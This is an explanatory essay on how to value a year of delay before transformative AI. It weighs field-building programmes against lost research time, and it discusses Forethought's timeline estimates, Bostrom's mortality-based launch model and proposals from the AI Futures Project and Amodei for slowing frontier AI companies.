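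That conclusion is unfair to the programme because it includes the governance capacity and public understanding lost with the year but leaves out any that the programme creates. Field-building, which means recruiting, training and funding people to work on AI safety, rarely produces only researchers. Some graduates join a regulator, advise legislators or explain AI to the public. Suppose the programme also trains 60 such people, each of whom reduces risk half as much as a researcher does. Over five years they add the equivalent of 150 researcher-years, which is enough to reverse the conclusion again.

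| Effect, in researcher-years | Research only | With other gains and costs | With officials and communicators too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 researchers work for five years | +1,100 | +1,100 | +1,100 |
| The field loses a year of research | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| The world loses a year of other gains | – | −500 | −500 |
| The world avoids a year of waiting costs | – | +300 | +300 |
| 60 officials and communicators work for five years | – | – | +150 |
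| Balance | +100 | −100 | +50 |

An evaluator who counts a benefit when valuing extra time therefore has to look for the same benefit in the programme. The evaluator could also find harms. If some of the 60 became lobbyists against safety rules, for example, the programme would deserve less credit.

### Which decisions can change

Raising the rate from 200 to 240 changes the conclusion only for programmes that add between 200 and 240 researchers for each year they bring transformative AI closer. A programme that adds 150 isn't worthwhile at either rate, while one that adds 300 is worthwhile at both. The same range applies to plans that gain time by reducing research. If a field of 1,220 people sent 220 of them to campaign for delay and gained a year, the decision would be a mistake at a rate of 200 but a good one at 240.

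The training programme discussed earlier adds ten researchers but brings transformative AI forward by three weeks, so it gains about 174 researchers for each year lost. It would pass only if the required rate fell below 174, which means the losses from waiting would have to exceed the other gains by at least 0.13 units per unit of research.

In the worked decision, the other gains from extra time exceed its drawbacks by 0.2 units per unit of research. Including both raises the number of added researchers needed to make up for a lost year by 20%. This matters much less than not knowing whether a programme speeds AI up by two months or by eight. But if the net gain were 2 units, the number needed would be 600, and the verdict based on research alone would change for every programme that adds between 200 and 600 researchers per year lost.

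### Forethought's estimate for 2027, 2035 and 2045

In January 2026, Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, published a rough research note called *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*. The note tries to quantify some effects of waiting besides changes in the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems take control from humans. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, and estimates how good the future would be in each if no takeover occurred.

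Its two authors, Mia and Will, each estimated the chances of avoiding four kinds of failure. Multiplying the four probabilities gives a rough value for the future, on a scale where 1 means an outcome close to the best possible is nearly certain.

| Chance, given no AI takeover and success in the rows above | Mia: 2027 | Mia: 2035 | Mia: 2045 | Will: 2027 | Will: 2035 | Will: 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
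| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly all resources | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough power goes to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| People reflect well on their values and strike good bargains | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
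| Product | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

The note gives 0.14 for Mia's 2045 product, but her four numbers multiply to about 0.157. (Will's multiply to 0.042, but the note gives 0.043.) With the correction, Mia's future is worth 1.75 times as much in the 2035 world as in the 2045 world, instead of the note's 1.93 times.

The value rises from 2027 to 2035 and falls from 2035 to 2045 on both Mia's and Will's numbers. It rises by a factor of 1.29 for Mia and 1.54 for Will, or 3.2% and 5.5% a year. It then falls by 5.5% a year for Mia and 4.7% for Will, using the recomputed products. Will is far more pessimistic than Mia at every date, mostly because he doubts that people with good enough values will hold power.

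Forethought expects the final stretch of AI progress to be slower in worlds where transformative AI arrives later, which would give institutions more warning and more chance to use AI that people still control. Institutions would also have had years to get used to weaker AI and to understand the problems better.

The fall after 2035 comes largely from China. Mia considers the chance that a country gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate all its rivals. For China she puts it at 10%, 30% and 50% at the three dates, and for the United States at 85%, 55% and 35%. If China gets the advantage, she thinks there is a 50% chance that a tiny group ends up in control. If the United States gets it, the chance of a coup there is 22%, 10% or 7%. The total risk in 2027 is therefore

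0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22 = 24%.

The same calculation gives about 21% for 2035 and 27% for 2045, slightly more than the 25% she uses. Waiting makes an American coup less likely and a Chinese lead more likely, and after 2035 the second effect is larger. Someone who thought the two countries equally prone to such a takeover would get 6% for 2045, lower than for 2035, so this part of the fall would disappear.

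Mia also worries that by 2045 AI might spread persuasive ideologies that corrupt people's values. That row accounts for most of the fall in her product, while the row about who holds power accounts for most of the fall in Will's. Mia calls all her numbers guesses she can't fully explain, except those for extreme concentration of power. Will is especially unsure of his numbers for how well people would reflect and bargain.

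The ratios matter for someone choosing which world to prepare for. Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world or by 1.4 points in the 2027 world, and thinks the two worlds equally likely. The 2027 work is better if the ratio is 1.29, as Mia estimates, because 1.4 is more than 1.29, but the 2035 work is better if the ratio is 1.54, as Will estimates. Mia and Will admit that they might have rated the 2027 world best if they had made the estimates on a different day.

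### A later world is not the same as a delayed one

The figures of 3.2% and 5.5% a year don't isolate the value of other gains from a year of delay, because Forethought compares worlds that differ in more than their dates. If AI research takes until 2035 to automate, that is probably because AI is harder to build than many people expect, and each further improvement is probably harder too. This is a large part of why Forethought expects slower progress afterwards. A law that postponed automation by eight years wouldn't make AI any harder to build. Progress could even be faster once the law lapsed, if chips and better algorithms had accumulated in the meantime.

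China's position also depends on the cause of the delay. In the 2035 world, Chinese companies have had eight more years to catch up with competitors working at full speed. China would catch up sooner if only American companies slowed down, and might not catch up at all if both countries slowed down equally. A delay from a working international agreement might leave the world better off than Forethought estimates, because governments would have learned to cooperate on AI.

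The annual rates still give a sense of scale if we pretend that a delay would have the same effect. Suppose the risk of takeover is 10% and a year of alignment research removes a tenth of it. The chance of avoiding takeover then rises from 90% to 91%, a relative improvement of about 1.1%. If the year also made the future 3.2% better, the other gains would be worth nearly three times as much as the research, and the exchange rate would rise from 200 to almost 800.

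If the risk is 75% instead, removing a tenth of it raises the chance of avoiding takeover from 25% to 32.5%, an improvement of 30%. Adding 3.2% raises the rate only from 200 to about 221. The less likely people think takeover is, therefore, the more reason they have to care about an extra year's other effects. They also have more to lose from a badly timed year. With a 10% risk, an extra year after 2035 that made the future 4.7% worse would do more harm than its alignment research did good.

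### Other dangers and rivals

Until transformative AI arrives, the world remains exposed to wars, pandemics and misuse of existing AI. In Mia's and Will's estimates, the chance of avoiding such catastrophes is 1 to 1.5 percentage points lower in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, a drop of less than 0.2 points a year.

Even a small yearly background risk limits how long it is worth waiting to launch advanced AI. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder weighs this risk against the one-off risk of launching. The best time to launch is when waiting another year would improve the chance of a safe launch by no more than that year's background risk. Suppose the background risk is 0.2% a year and safety work removes a tenth of the AI risk each year. At an AI risk of 10%, another year improves the chance of a safe launch by 1.1%, so waiting is clearly right. At 2%, the improvement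 is only about 0.2%, so there is no reason to wait longer. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

A rival can impose a much tighter limit. The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown by the United States alone could gain at most about a year, because China would have caught up by then. The downsides might be small for the first few months, since the American lead would otherwise go unused, but they would grow steeply as the lead ran out. The group adds that racing may not protect the lead either, because China could steal the most capable models as soon as American companies finish them.

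Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, shows that restraint can be the better choice even for a purely selfish country. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if the country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, there is a strong case for rushing too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, and winning may well not be worth that risk. How much a country loses by holding back for a year therefore depends partly on whether each government expects the other to hold back, and talk of an inevitable race can increase that loss.

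Carlsmith supports building the ability to slow AI down, but he worries about other risks. An international regime strict enough to work would tend to concentrate power over AI in a few hands. A poorly designed one could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. These risks depend on how governments gain the extra year, so an evaluator can't estimate them from the length of the delay.

### Lives lost while waiting

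About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, many of them from diseases that advanced AI might help cure. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) centres his analysis on these deaths and compares launching superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it.

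Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise their life expectancy to 1,400 years. If the only choices are to launch now or never, launching gives people more expected years of life whenever

(1 − risk of death from AI) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

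The choice is usually between now and later, though, and then the answer is much less extreme. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* the yearly rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, *r* is 0.105 and people should launch once the risk is down to 19%. But if that covers only alignment research, and other gains reduce the risk at half that rate, the combined *r* is 0.158 and people should wait until the risk is down to 13%.

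| Risk if people launched today | Best wait with research alone | Best wait with other gains too |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none |
| 15% | none | 9 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 8.4 years |

Including the other gains changes the conclusion from "launch now" to "wait" only if today's risk is between 13% and 19%. If today's risk is 50%, the other gains shorten the wait because the risk falls faster, and people still launch at a lower risk than they would with alignment research alone.

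In Bostrom's model, if the starting risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, discounting future years by 3% a year lengthens the best wait before launch from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it is best to launch immediately. The old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose.

### How far to trust the mortality argument

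The result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful launch raises life expectancy to 1,400 years. If it rose only to 60 years, waiting would be worthwhile under the same formula until the risk fell to about 6%. From a starting risk of 20%, that would take almost 11 years, compared with eight months under the 1,400-year assumption.

The death rate in the model is also too high for short delays. A life expectancy of 40 years implies a constant rate of 2.5% a year, but the actual rate is about 0.8%, or 62 million deaths among some eight billion people. Most people alive today are young enough to survive a delay of a few years. With a rate of 0.8% in the formula, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk fell to about 6%, although the death rate would rise slowly as people aged.

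This difference can determine whether a programme that adds 220 researchers is worth a lost year. Suppose the risk is 20% and a year of research removes 2 percentage points of it. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die during the year, and each would have had an 80% chance of a very long life, so waiting also loses about 2 points, which cancels the research gain. With other gains still at 0.5, the exchange rate is 200 × (1 + 0.5 − 1), or 100, and the programme is easily worth a lost year. With the actual death rate, waiting loses about 0.64 points, the exchange rate is about 236, and the programme is not worth a lost year.

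A deeper objection is that the model leaves out everyone not yet born. Extinction would prevent all future generations, whereas a year's delay would only postpone a better world for them. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that someone who gives future people equal weight could favour very long delays if they reduced the risk of extinction. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with the caveat that a full answer would have to include such considerations. The model also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, with the rest living for centuries, an equivalence few people would accept.

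The Swedish mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom is more cautious than that, since he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Still, people would die during the wait, and an evaluator who doesn't count their deaths against waiting is assuming that those people don't matter.

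### Early years and late years

A year just before transformative AI may be worth several ordinary ones, though so far every year has counted the same. In a fuller version of his model, Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest in the weeks and months after a powerful system exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it in their work. He expects them to run out of easy improvements after a year or so. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years between building the system and deploying it widely. In some, it is also best to build the system sooner.

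The AI Futures Project made a similar argument in August 2026 when it proposed ways to slow American AI companies. It argues that extra time achieves more late in the process, because going too fast is more dangerous then and the available AI is smarter. It expects this AI to help with governance as well as alignment, for example by auditing companies' confidential records. The group's four proposals add the extra time at different points in the process.

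| Proposal | When most of the extra time comes |
|---|---|
| Companies temporarily stop improving their best models | At whatever level AI has reached |
| Companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish | While AI is still relatively weak |
| Companies may use only models finished at least nine months earlier for AI research | When AI is more capable |
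| The government caps each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors | When the assessors find the most danger |

The nine-month rule would probably also let the public use a new model before its developer used it to build the next one. That would help people adapt, because they would see what AI can do before it sped up AI research.

To see how much the timing can matter, suppose again that transformative AI is six years away and 1,000 people work on alignment. In the last year, AI help triples everyone's research. Other gains only double, from the equivalent of 500 researcher-years to 1,000, because AI can draft a regulation but can't bring an election forward. Costs triple to 900, because companies are running more dangerous models. (All these figures are invented.)

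If a programme removes one of the five ordinary years, the world loses a net 1,200 researcher-years' worth of protection. Each new recruit works four ordinary years and the more productive final year, which together count as seven ordinary years, so 220 recruits contribute 1,540 and the programme is worthwhile. If the same one-year acceleration removes the final year instead, the world loses 3,100 (3,000 + 1,000 − 900). The recruits then work five ordinary years and contribute only 1,100, so the programme is a serious mistake.

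There are still reasons to act early. The AI Futures Project points out that a government that plans to slow AI later may change its mind. By the time people agree that AI has automated coding, it may already have passed more dangerous milestones. An early slowdown also sets a precedent that makes a later one easier. Chip design and other work with long lead times has to start early for the results to be ready in the late period. That period may already be close, since AI Futures Project members' median estimates for when AI will fully automate coding range from 2027 to 2030.

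Bostrom worries that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help.

### One or two years, or many

Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, and wrote in November that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project the next day, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that making the risks that small would take many years. He doesn't believe that companies are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the research. The American lead is much shorter than the time he thinks they need, so he expects that only an international agreement could provide enough.

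This disagreement affects where the value of an extra year comes from. If alignment needs two more years of work and companies have one, an extra year gives them enough time, and nearly all its value comes from research. If alignment needs ten years, an extra year of research still leaves them eight years short. New recruits could make up the difference only if the field grew to ten times its size and research sped up in proportion. The year would be useful mainly if governments used it to agree on a longer slowdown. If there were a 10% chance of that, the year would raise the chance of having enough time by up to ten percentage points, but its value would appear to be near zero if only research were counted.

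Lifland's recommendations fit this second case. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused, he would have American companies continue as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Amodei still rejects a pause.

Nobody knows how many years of research alignment needs. If someone thinks every number from one to twenty is equally likely, each extra year, whether the second or the twelfth, adds five percentage points to their estimate of the chance that alignment is solved in time. They have reason to value both the research and the chance of an agreement, and can't dismiss one year as too short to matter.

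The delays that companies have adopted are much shorter than a year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve future ones. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates how long each step would delay dangerous AI, though all of these estimates are very uncertain.

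| Step | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI takes over AI research | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 and for every improved model | 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
| Six-week postponement of one training run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost laughably inadequate. He had compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and he now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate today's AI from the most dangerous kind, in which case the waiting periods would total 84 days.

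The six-week postponement looks even weaker, since it delayed dangerous AI by only two or three days, which are worth fewer than two researchers at 200 researchers per year of delay. But The Straits Times reports that the postponement let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems. The count is Anthropic's own, and the report doesn't give the number that were serious. Even if only a small share were, the fixes could be worth far more than three days of delay. Staff had six weeks to do this work, so an evaluator has to value it separately from the delay.
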